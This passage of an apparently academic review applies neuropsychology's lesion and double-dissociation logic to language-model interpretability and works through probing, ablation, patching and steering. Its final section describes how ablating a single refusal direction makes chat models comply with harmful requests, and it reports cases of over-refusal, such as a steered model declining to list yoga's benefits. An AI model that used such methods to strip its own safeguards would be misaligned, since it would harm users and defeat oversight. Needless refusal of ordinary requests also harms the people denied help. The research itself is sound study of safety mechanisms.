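Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, tried this on a very small scale. They trained a network with eight inputs, 16 units in the middle and eight outputs to copy a string of eight ones and zeros, but to flip the last three digits if the first four were all the same. Of the possible strings, 224 followed the copying rule and 32 were exceptions. They then damaged the network in various ways and counted the errors.

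| Damage | Errors on the rule | Errors on the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink all connections | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Remove one middle unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Remove a different middle unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Remove one connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Remove a different connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

The last two rows show a double dissociation from two single connections, in a network that nobody had divided into modules. But the researchers did not think this refuted the inference. In so small a network, one unit or connection can have a large effect on the output, so the processing is not really spread across the network. They doubted the same would happen in a large network.

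Later work supported them. *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems* (Bullinaria, 2003) reports that the apparent double dissociations became single ones as Bullinaria and Chater made their networks larger. Regular items survived damage better than irregular ones, because training on one regular item also strengthens the others, and common items survived better than rare ones. Comparing items that differed in both regularity and frequency could still produce a misleading double dissociation. In a network with 100 middle units, common irregular items survived mild damage better than rare regular ones, but the order reversed under heavier damage. A single resource is therefore enough to explain the pattern of patients A and B in the invented table.

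David Plaut's 1995 network produced a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words, although no part of it dealt only with one kind. It read words by way of their meanings, using one set of connections to produce a rough version of a word's meaning and another set, arranged in a loop, to clean it up. Removing 20% of the connections that produced the rough version severely impaired the reading of abstract words and relatively spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the clean-up connections impaired the reading of concrete words more. Concrete words have more features of meaning, so the clean-up loop learned to correct them more strongly. The network could therefore still read them from a worse rough version, but it depended more on the loop to do so, and damage to the loop impaired them more.

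Bullinaria sees no conflict between this result and his own, since Plaut damaged two places that contribute to the two kinds of word to different degrees. The dispute is partly about what to call a module. Someone could correctly infer from the lesions that the two places did different jobs, but calling them the concrete-word module and the abstract-word module would misdescribe both jobs.

Size does not remove the problem completely either. Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow trained a single network to form plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. They counted an ability as intact if it stayed at 95% or more of its original level and as impaired if it fell to 50% or less. In 126 copies, regular verbs were intact and irregular verbs impaired. In one copy the pattern was reversed, which made a double dissociation by a strict standard,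 but an extremely rare one.

Random damage can also fail to reveal modules that do exist. Bullinaria and Chater describe a network of 400 units in which one group of 100 does long multiplication, another group of 100 does long division, and both tasks use the other 200. A large random lesion would almost always damage both groups, so the two abilities would fail together. Finding no double dissociation is therefore weak evidence against separate mechanisms unless the researcher has targeted the lesions well.

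### Damaging circuits that people designed

Electronic circuits are a stricter test of the method than trained networks, because engineers know what every part of a circuit does, while trained networks are hard to interpret even when intact. Chater and Ganis used a flip-flop, a small memory circuit with seven logic gates. It can repeat each signal it receives, or hold on to one signal and keep producing it. They damaged the circuit in every way they had defined. Five of these lesions stopped only the repeating, nine stopped only the holding, and 16 stopped both.

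Roughly, one half of the circuit lets signals in or shuts them out, the other half stores the latest signal, and both tasks use both halves. The double dissociation would lead a neuropsychologist to reject this description, although it is the closest to the truth. The neuropsychologist might instead infer a repeating module and a holding module, neither of which exists, and attribute the joint failures to some switch between them. Chater and Ganis trace the error to the idea that a damaged part just has less of some resource. A broken gate can instead start computing a different function, and two equally severe faults in the same gate can have opposite effects on the tasks.

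Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did something similar with the chip from an early Atari games console. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors, removed them one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game.

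If disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong from running and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, the two form a double dissociation by the usual definition. But Jonas and Kording call the idea of a Donkey Kong transistor "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and a game that doesn't use an operation still runs without it. Jonas and Kording also doubt that the pattern would hold for other games.

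"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" attributes some of the problem to the tasks. A video game uses a large part of the chip, so when removing a transistor stops a game from running, the researcher learns very little about what that transistor did. The lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. A refusal benchmark may be closer to a video game than to an arithmetic operation, since a model has to read a request, work out what the user wants and compose a reply. If deleting part of a model stopped refusals about weapons but not about fraud, that would not establish that the model has separate refusal habits, because the deleted part might only have handled chemistry vocabulary. The researcher would need to check whether the model could still answer harmless chemistry questions.

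### Davies's reply

Davies accepts that networks without separate modules can produce double dissociations, but thinks the critics are attacking a rule that neuropsychologists never needed, namely that a double dissociation proves there are separate modules. Teuber did once call double dissociation the requirement for "conclusive proof", but no evidence in any science logically guarantees a theory that explains it. On Davies's account, neuropsychologists infer the best available explanation. The network studies matter because they add serious competing explanations.

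Bayes' theorem shows how much one observation should move the balance between two competitors. Let D be the double dissociation, "two" the theory of separate routes and "one" the theory of a single route. Then

P(two | D) / P(one | D) = [P(D | two) / P(D | one)] × [P(two) / P(one)]

The last ratio is the odds before the observation. The middle ratio, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the observation favours separate routes.

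An imaginary example from Davies supports keeping Teuber's original requirement of different lesion sites, which later neuropsychologists dropped. The example has two patients and assumes that a brain has only two locations. If the brain has a single route, the chance that the patients show a double dissociation is 0.001. If it has two routes, they are equally likely to have separate locations or to both be spread over the whole brain. With separate locations, the chance of a double dissociation is 0.1 if the lesions are in different places and zero if they are in the same place, or 0.05 on average. With both routes spread over the whole brain, the chance is again 0.001. Averaging 0.05 and 0.001 gives 0.0255, so the double dissociation favours two routes by 25.5 to 1. If a scan shows that the lesions are in different places, the average becomes 0.0505 and the ratio rises to 50.5 to 1.

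Other evidence can outweigh a ratio of 25.5. If it had already made a single route 100 times more likely than separate routes, a single route would still be about four times more likely after this result. The calculation also compares only two theories, so a result that favours separate routes over a single route may not favour them over a system like Plaut's, in which both parts contribute to both tasks, but unequally.

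Chater's conclusion is fairly close to Davies's. He denies that double dissociation is a reliable general principle for discovering modules, but thinks each case can count as evidence on its merits. He also thinks even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if a whole class of theories cannot reproduce it. Refusal that survived the complete loss of recognition would be such a dissociation, because a model that refuses only through recognition could not produce it.

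Davies's reply is weakest in its probabilities, which for brains are mostly guesses. For Plunkett and Bandelow's network, Davies puts the chance of a double dissociation without separate routes at about 1.3 in a million, which is the chance that two damaged copies drawn at random would be one of the 126 and the single exception. But Plunkett and Bandelow didn't draw two copies at random. They examined all 13,720 and found both patterns in one network. A researcher who deletes thousands of parts of a language model and reports the two that dissociate most clearly is also selecting from many results, so the dissociation is much weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than if the two parts had been chosen at random.

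## How can part of a language model be removed or replaced?

Before removing part of a language model, a researcher has to decide what counts as a part. The usual choices are attention heads, neurons, directions in activation space, and the features found by sparse autoencoders.

### What there is to remove

Each layer of a typical language model contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), which processes the activation at each word position separately. Neither overwrites the activation. As Barez and colleagues explain, they add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream:

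activation after the layer = activation before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can change one without changing the others in that layer. Suppose a model has to judge whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true. One head might carry information about Chicago to the end of the sentence. Replacing that head's output would stop it from carrying this information, although other heads might still do so.

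Neurons are smaller parts inside the MLP block, and each one computes a single number from the activation. According to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. To remove a neuron, the researcher sets its number to zero or another constant.

A direction is a pattern across the numbers in an activation, such as 0.6 of the first number plus 0.8 of the second. Many heads and neurons can contribute to it. Unlike heads and neurons, directions are not built in by the model's designers, and there are infinitely many of them, so researchers need a way to choose one. They can compare activations on two kinds of text, or train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. These dictionary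 entries are called features, and researchers hope that each corresponds to a recognisable concept. Barez and colleagues list several known problems with this method, including that training again with a different random seed may produce different features.

### Do neurons have one main job?

Researchers turned to directions and features partly because neurons looked like poor targets. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons were like that, removing one would damage several unrelated abilities at once, as a brain injury can.

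In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this picture is mostly wrong. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures were extensions of one job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing.

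In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic reached a similar view by looking at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model makes the model more likely to output "John" both when the text is a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron seems to have two unrelated functions if we look only at its inputs, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

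This claim differs from Cammarata's and is less reassuring for someone planning a lesion. Removing the "John" neuron could affect answers about both computer security and the Bible, even though its output always means the same thing. But the effect might be too small to notice, because Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

Researchers also disagree about how many neurons matter at a time. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised MLP blocks of one Qwen model. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They still found some neurons with several unrelated functions. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons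 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% claim, which still rests mainly on Goodfire's own audits. But even if the claim is right, judging a statement in a large model may involve so many neurons that removing them one at a time reveals little. That is a good practical reason for working with directions, which can summarise the contributions of many neurons.

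### Reading an activation with a probe

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, distinguish methods that observe a network from methods that intervene in it. Probes only observe. The main methods answer different questions:

| Method | What the researcher does | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Reads a property from the activation | Is the information present? |
| Ablation | Removes a part's contribution | Does the model need this part? |
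| Patching | Copies in an activation from another prompt | Is this activation enough to change the answer? |
| Steering | Adds a direction to the activation | Is a push along this direction enough to change the answer? |

An invented model with three numbers in each activation, instead of thousands, can illustrate all of these methods. Its activation at the full stop averages (2, 1, 0) after true statements and (0.2, −1.4, 0) after false ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (1.8, 2.4, 0), which has length 3. Dividing by 3 gives a direction of length 1, r = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

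To use r as a probe, the researcher multiplies the matching numbers in h and r and adds the results to get h·r. For the average true statement this is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, and for the average false statement it is −1.0. The researcher can classify a statement as true if h·r is above the midpoint, 0.5.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) built probes in this way in *The Geometry of Truth*, using simple statements about where cities are and which of two numbers is larger. They also built probes with logistic regression, which searches for a direction that separates true from false statements well. In the larger Llama 2 models, both kinds of probe generalised about equally well to statements on new topics.

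A probe can find information in a model that the model never uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked sparse autoencoder features by how closely they matched a probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Removing the features that ranked highly on both lists flipped the model's answers much more often than removing the same number of random features or of features that only the probe used.

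*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the activations that corresponded to the objects, but replacing those parts did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes could recover little about the count. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a part plays no role.

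### Ablation and the choice of replacement value

Researchers ablate a head or neuron by replacing its output with another value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the part's average output over many statements, and resampling ablation uses its output on another statement chosen at random. None of these values carries information about the current statement, so if the model gets worse at telling true statements from false ones, it apparently depended on the part's original output.

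A bad replacement can itself damage the model's performance. Suppose a head adds 10 to some number in the activation whatever the statement is. The head provides no information about whether the statement is true, but the later layers were trained with that 10 always present. Zero ablation could ruin the model's answers and make the head look essential, while mean ablation would change nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled, since there is nothing special about zero. But the mean may also be a value that the part never produces. Resampling avoids this, but it might insert information about Toronto while the rest of the model is processing a statement about Chicago.

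Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two sources of damage when part of a model is removed or replaced: "deletion", the loss of information about the input, and "spoofing", the insertion of misleading information. Researchers who want to know whether a part matters are interested only in deletion. Spoofing also violates Caramazza's assumption about patients, that damage removes things and adds nothing new.

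Their answer is to use the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the intact model's output on input x, M(x, a) is its output when the researcher fixes the part at a, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are. The constant is the same for every input, so it can't provide information about a particular statement. If another equally uninformative replacement makes the model perform worse, spoofing must cause the extra damage. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it step by step by computer.

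Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences that it had to complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Zero ablation therefore made a typical component look about nine times as important as optimal ablation did. The true exaggeration may be larger, because Li and Janson acknowledge that even the best constant can give the rest of the model slightly misleading input.

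Optimal ablation depends on the test statements as much as the other methods do, so the test needs false statements as well as true ones. If every statement were true, the best constant might be one that makes the model answer "true". The model would then keep a perfect score after losing the information, and the part would look unnecessary.

Barez and colleagues calculate a necessity score for each ablation, which is 1 minus the ratio of performance after the ablation to performance before it. If accuracy falls from 96% to 60%, the score is 1 − 60/96 = 0.375. This is a large loss, because a model that had lost the ability completely would still get half the answers right by guessing, which gives a score of only 0.48.

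They also define specificity, the effect on the target task divided by the total effect on all the tasks tested. If the same ablation lowers accuracy by 36 points on true/false judgements, 3 on translation and 1 on grammar, its specificity is 36/40, or 0.9. High specificity is a single dissociation expressed as a number, so it has the same weakness. The true/false judgements may just have been harder than the other tasks.

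### Removing one direction

Directional ablation removes only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction:

h' = h − (h·r)r

The direction r must have length 1. In the invented model, the average true statement has h = (2, 1, 0) and h·r = 2. Subtracting 2r = (1.2, 1.6, 0) from h leaves h' = (0.8, −0.6, 0). The reading of h' is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so it has no component along r. The average false statement, (0.2, −1.4, 0), has a reading of −1 and also becomes (0.8, −0.6, 0) after the ablation. Later layers therefore receive the same activation for both and cannot distinguish them.

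If the researcher removed a direction in only one layer, a later layer could add it back. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, therefore applied the formula at every layer and word position. They asked Qwen and Gemma models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple factual statements, then counted how many correct answers to true statements became wrong. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found five perpendicular directions, and removing any mixture of them that they sampled switched every answer from "Yes" to "No". Barez and colleagues warn that finding one direction that controls a behaviour doesn't mean it is the only one.

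A model that had only lost the ability to tell true statements from false ones might guess, or give the same answer to everything. Always answering "No" to true statements fits the second possibility, but it could also mean that the ablation pushed the model towards "No". The search for directions makes such a push more likely, because the team trained each direction partly so that removing it from a true statement would produce "No".

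The invented model shows how removing a direction can bias a model's answers. Its readings are 2 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and removal sets every reading to 0, which is closer to the reading for false. If the model answers "true" whenever the reading is above 0.5, it will then call every statement false. The researcher could instead set every reading to 0.5, the average, by adding 0.5r back after the ablation. This gives (1.1, −0.2, 0), which still carries no information about truth but favours neither answer.

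### Patching in both directions

In activation patching, the replacement comes from a second prompt that differs in some chosen way. Marks and Tegmark gave Llama 2 13B a prompt ending with the claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked it to label the claim. They then did the following:

1. They replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which made the claim true, ran the model and saved its activations.
2. They ran the Chicago prompt again, but replaced the activation at one layer and word position with the saved one.
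3. They let the rest of the calculation continue and measured how far the model had moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".
4. They repeated this for each layer and position.

Three groups of activations had large effects. The first was at the city's name and probably represented the city. The second was at the end of the statement, including the full stop. The third was at the end of the prompt and already encoded the answer, so copying an activation from it changes the answer but doesn't show how the model classified the statement as true or false. Marks and Tegmark used the second group for the rest of their study because it seemed to hold information about the whole statement.

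In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, denoising means copying activations from a prompt that produces the behaviour of interest into one that doesn't, and noising means copying them the other way. If the behaviour is answering "TRUE", denoising copies an activation from the Toronto prompt into the Chicago prompt to test whether it is enough to restore that answer. Noising copies an activation from the Chicago prompt into the Toronto prompt to test whether the model needed the original activation to keep that answer.

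The results can differ if, for example, parts A and B are both active on the true statement and both inactive on the false one, and the researcher patches only A.

| What "TRUE" requires | A copied into the false statement's run | A copied into the true statement's run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | Answer stays "FALSE" | Answer changes to "FALSE" |
| Either A or B | Answer changes to "TRUE" | Answer stays "TRUE" |

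A researcher would miss A in the first case by using only denoising, and in the second by using only noising. The second case matters especially for ablation, because a part that does the job can seem unnecessary if another part can do it too. Some models also show self-repair, where other parts make up for the removed part.

The choice of prompts determines what patching can find. Swapping Chicago for Toronto can reveal parts of the model that handle the difference between the cities, but not parts that do the same thing for both, such as recognising that the sentence is in English. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of altering the prompt and measuring the effect could also lead to different conclusions about the same model.

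*MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) reports apparently conflicting results from patching and ablating attention heads on GPT-2 small's name-completion task. Replacing each head's output with its output on an altered sentence (patching) weakened the right answer most for the three heads that earlier research had picked out. But replacing all three heads' outputs with averages (ablation) hardly changed the model's preference for the right name, which went from 3.484 to 3.520. At least two differences between the experiments could explain this. The altered sentence may have supplied misleading information that the averages did not, and the patching experiment held the other heads' outputs fixed, so those heads could not compensate.

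### Steering

To steer a model, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to its activation:

h' = h + αr

The number α sets the size and sign of the change. In the invented model, adding 3r to the average activation for false statements gives (0.2, −1.4, 0) + (1.8, 2.4, 0) = (2, 1, 0), which is the average activation for true statements. Patching in that average would give the same result. In a real model, patching also copies everything else that differs between two prompts, such as which city they mention, while steering changes the activation only along r.

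Marks and Tegmark took directions from statements about cities and used them to steer a model's judgements about the meanings of Spanish words. They measured the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", and divided the change that steering produced by the normal gap between true and false statements. If false statements average −0.6, true ones average 0.8, and steering raises the false ones to 0.59, the effect is (0.59 + 0.6)/(0.8 + 0.6) = 0.85. A score of 0 means steering did nothing, and a score of 1 means it made the model treat false statements like true ones.

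In Llama 2 13B, a direction from the difference in averages scored 0.85 when added to false statements and 0.97 when subtracted from true ones. A direction from logistic regression scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements almost equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the experiment with the difference in averages and got 0.88 and 0.98, so that result seems reliable.

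A direction can also change the answer without representing truth. Marks and Tegmark built one from text that had likely and unlikely endings but contained no factual statements. It was a poor guide to truth on several datasets, but it scored 0.70 and 0.54 for changing the answer in the same model. They suggest this happened because the true statements about Spanish words also tended to be more probable. Successful steering shows that adding a direction is enough to change the answer, but strong steering may do so by creating an off-distribution activation, one the model would not reach on normal input. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, gives a similar warning about zero ablation.

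### How this compares with a brain lesion

All these interventions are temporary. The researcher changes numbers during a calculation but not the model's stored connections, so the next run starts with an intact model. HM's temporal lobe damage, by contrast, was permanent. A researcher can test a model on the same 1,000 statements before, during and after a lesion, then try a different lesion on the same model. Patients may also develop new strategies in the years after an injury, which a model with fixed connections cannot do from one run to the next.

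The researcher also controls how severe the damage is. For example, removing half of the reading along r turns (2, 1, 0) into (1.4, 0.2, 0). Removing the reading in steps shows how each ability declines. This could help with the problem that patients A and B posed earlier, because the researcher can see whether two abilities fail at different levels of damage to one resource. Neuropsychologists had to compare patients whose injuries differed in both place and severity. They also could not do anything like patching, because nobody can copy the state of a patient's brain from one moment to another.

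When a researcher removes r from an activation, we know exactly which numbers changed, but not necessarily which functions were affected. The direction r may combine truth with familiarity, grammar or a property nobody has named. Brain lesions are imprecise too, but anatomists can describe the damaged region without first deciding what it does. Researchers usually find a direction by looking for a particular property, so they often name the direction before testing what else it represents.

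Removing only the parts that designers built in would not solve this problem. Jonas and Kording removed individual transistors, which are clearly defined parts, and still found apparent "Donkey Kong transistors", which seemed to be needed only for that game. A head or neuron also has clear boundaries, but they may not match those of any process that a psychologist would recognise. Whether a direction is a better target depends on what else changes when the researcher removes it.

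## Do refusal scores come from recognising harm?

If refusal depends on recognising harm, researchers should be able to destroy refusal and spare recognition, but not the reverse. Most have intervened on refusal, and their results fit this assumption fairly well. There is much less evidence from damaging recognition, which is the test that could prove the assumption wrong.

### One direction that turns refusal on and off

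Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In each model, they compared activations on harmful and harmless requests and found one direction that controlled refusal. Removing this direction made the models answer many harmful requests that they normally refused, while increasing activation along it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

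The team used two scores. One counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and the other used a separate model to judge whether the reply was safe. Removing the direction lowered both scores, so the models were giving more harmful replies, not merely dropping their stock phrases or writing nonsense.

A refusal score can therefore depend on a very narrow part of a model's activity, but this experiment doesn't show what that part represents. The models normally refused nearly all of the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones, so the direction could represent harm, the decision to refuse, or alarming vocabulary. Removing any of these might lower the score. The yoga reply is just as ambiguous, because Gemma may have classified yoga as dangerous, or it may have started to refuse and then generated a reason to match.

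The direction also doesn't account for everything that keeps a model's answers safe. Without it, Llama 2 70B complied with 62.9% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), but with only 4.4% when it had its usual prompt, which includes safety guidelines. Refusals may have more than one source, since *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found partly separate features in Gemma 2 for refusing harmful content and for refusing questions about the model itself.

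### Reading harm and refusal at different positions

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. Chat software puts formatting markers around the user's request, including some between the request and the reply. The researchers recorded activations at the last word of the request and at the last marker before the reply. The model has processed the whole request by its last word, and the markers that follow are the same for every request. If the activations at the two positions carry different information, the difference must therefore come from how the model processed the request.

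The model usually refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, so the two clusters of activations from these requests could reflect either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at harmful requests the model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused, and checked which cluster their activations fell closer to.

| Request | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster just before the reply |
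|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model accepted it | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refused it | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those just before the reply grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or comply. So when a model wrongly accepted a harmful request, its activation at the end of the request still resembled those for other harmful requests.

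Requests that a model gets wrong are unusual, though, and those that one model refuses may simply look worse to every model. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, addressed this by comparing 15 open models on the same prompts. If one model refuses a prompt and another answers it, activations that reflect only how harmful the prompt is can't predict both decisions. The team used this to define a statistic that is 0 for a reading shared by all models. It was 0.45 for the probability that a model's reply would open with a refusal, which is a direct measure of the model's decision. The harm reading scored 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply, which supports the separation that Zhao and colleagues found.

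But the reading at the end of the request did not detect harm very well. Mishra and colleagues used harmful requests that sounded legitimate and harmless ones that sounded alarming. Even with 2,000 training examples of each kind, the reading ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one only 65% of the time. A simple classifier based only on words and pairs of words reached 75% with the same examples. Apparent recognition of harm may therefore depend a good deal on vocabulary. By contrast, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that a small Qwen model's refusals followed harm more closely than alarming wording, although over-refusals had initially made harm and refusal look more separate than they were.

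### The reply inversion task

Clusters show only what information is present, so Zhao and colleagues also used steering. Their harm direction runs from harmless to harmful requests at the end of the request, and their refusal direction runs from accepted to refused requests just before the reply. They report that the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). Yet steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the refusal rate could not distinguish the two directions.

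The team therefore designed a task in which a model that considers a request harmful should say something affirmative. After the request comes the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and the model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. These are the typical answers:

| Request | Steering | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Towards harm | Certainly |
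| Make a cake | Towards refusal | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Away from harm | No |
| Make a bomb | Towards refusal | No |

The results for the harm direction are good evidence that steering changes the model's judgement of harm. Steering towards harm makes a model refuse an ordinary request for a cake recipe, but answer "Certainly" when asked whether the cake could cause harm. A change in judgement would explain both responses, while a direction that merely promoted words of refusal, or words of agreement, would not.

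The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues conclude from the cake example that steering towards refusal mostly leaves the model's verdict unchanged. But "No" was already the right answer about the cake, and steering towards refusal also produced "No" about the bomb. The steering probably promoted the word "No" whatever the model's verdict was, rather than making the model classify bombs as harmless. If so, the answer about the cake doesn't reveal the verdict either. Neutral answers, such as "A" and "B", would have made a better test.

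In a public discussion of the work, a reader asked whether the "refusal rate" graphed for this task was really the rate of answering "No". If so, the reader argued, the refusal direction had failed to produce an actual refusal, because a model that answers "No" has answered the question. The researchers confirmed that the rate counted "No" answers. They replied that the direction seems to bring out words that mean refusal, which may be shallower than declining to answer, and that it is an open question whether models represent declining as such. If the prompt did not ask for "No" or "Certainly", they expected the model to sometimes decline to answer and sometimes still say something like "No".

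The harm direction's effect may not hold for every model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a rerun in which steering along this direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it first appeared to flip 23%, but it flipped none when the researchers repeated the test with a control, a random direction of the same strength.

### Why this is a one-way dissociation

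Steering a model towards refusal makes it refuse to help with a cake, apparently without making it classify cakes as harmful. Steering it towards harm changes both its harm classifications and its refusals. Nothing in these experiments changes recognition of harm without also changing refusal, so the dissociation is only one-way, as expected if recognising harm contributes to refusal.

Other results also suggest that recognising harm is separate from refusing. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests, the harm reading barely changed. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that a model without the attention heads that carry the refusal signal did not refuse, even when researchers greatly strengthened its recognition signal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that a multilingual model detects harm in its middle layers, while the change that produces a refusal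 happens in later ones. That would explain how a model can detect harm in several languages but refuse more reliably in some than in others.

However, cakes and bombs are easy to judge, so without a harder recognition task, these results can't rule out that both tasks rely on the same resource.

The dissociation also leaves open whether refusals need recognition at all, and Mishra and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they do. On their reworded prompts, the models refused 32% of the harmful requests, while the original version of the harm reading, set to raise the same number of false alarms, caught only 23%. If refusals depended entirely on this reading, the models should not have refused more harmful requests than it caught. Either refusals also depend on other information, or the reading captures only part of what the models recognise.

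### Removing the ability to produce harmful content

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (April 2026), Orgad, Wei and colleagues lesioned weights instead of directions in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. They collected harmful answers from versions of the models that no longer refused, and estimated how much each weight helped to produce them. Then they set the most important weights to zero, at most about one in 100,000, except for those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

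In Llama, removing the weights reduced the average harmfulness of answers under a jailbreak from 0.55 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The damaged model still labelled every harmful request as harmful, and its explanations of the harm scored 4.2 out of 5, down from 4.6. Its recognition got somewhat worse, since it now labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%. It also tended to refuse even to label or explain a request, so the researchers had to write the start of its answers to test whether it still could. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

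The team describes a double dissociation between producing harmful content and refusing, because damaging either one left the other intact. But a change in strictness alone could move the two scores in opposite directions, and Llama's refusal rate did rise from 85% to 99%. To check this, Orgad and colleagues also disabled refusal. The harmfulness of Llama's answers to a separate set of requests was still only 0.35, compared with 0.67 before the lesion, so strictness can't explain all of the effect.

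The team also made lesions that bear more directly on recognition and refusal. They removed weights linked to refusal and, in another copy, weights linked to labelling requests as harmful. The results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were:

| Weights removed | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests labelled harmful | Harmless requests labelled harmless | Quality of explanations (out of 5) |
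|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% | 100% | 5.0 |
| For harmful content | 100% | 90% | 88% | 3.9 |
| For refusal | 4% | 63% | 100% | 3.7 |
| For labelling | 81% | 0% | 100% | 4.5 |

The copy without its refusal weights is better at labelling requests than the copy without its labelling weights, but worse at refusing. This is a double dissociation by the argument about patients A and C, since neither copy can simply have lost more of one shared resource. The result also seems to count against the assumed mechanism, because the copy without its labelling weights refused 81% of the harmful requests even though it labelled none of them as harmful.

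That reading is probably too pessimistic. The copy labelled every request harmless, so it may still have recognised harm but been unable to answer "yes". Its explanations of harm were still good, although the prompts for those described the request as harmful. The 81% also comes only from harmful requests, so the copy may have been refusing indiscriminately. Its refusal rate on requests to explain a harm rose from 1% to 66%, which suggests that it was. Its accuracy on general reasoning tests also fell, from 66% to 51%.

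Orgad and colleagues could not remove Llama's ability to label requests without ruining its other abilities. The lesion that should have been the most informative is therefore available for only one model, where its result is ambiguous. A rerun with harmless requests in the refusal test and a less rigid test of recognition would be much more useful than another demonstration that researchers can switch refusal off.

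### Training recognition and refusal to move together

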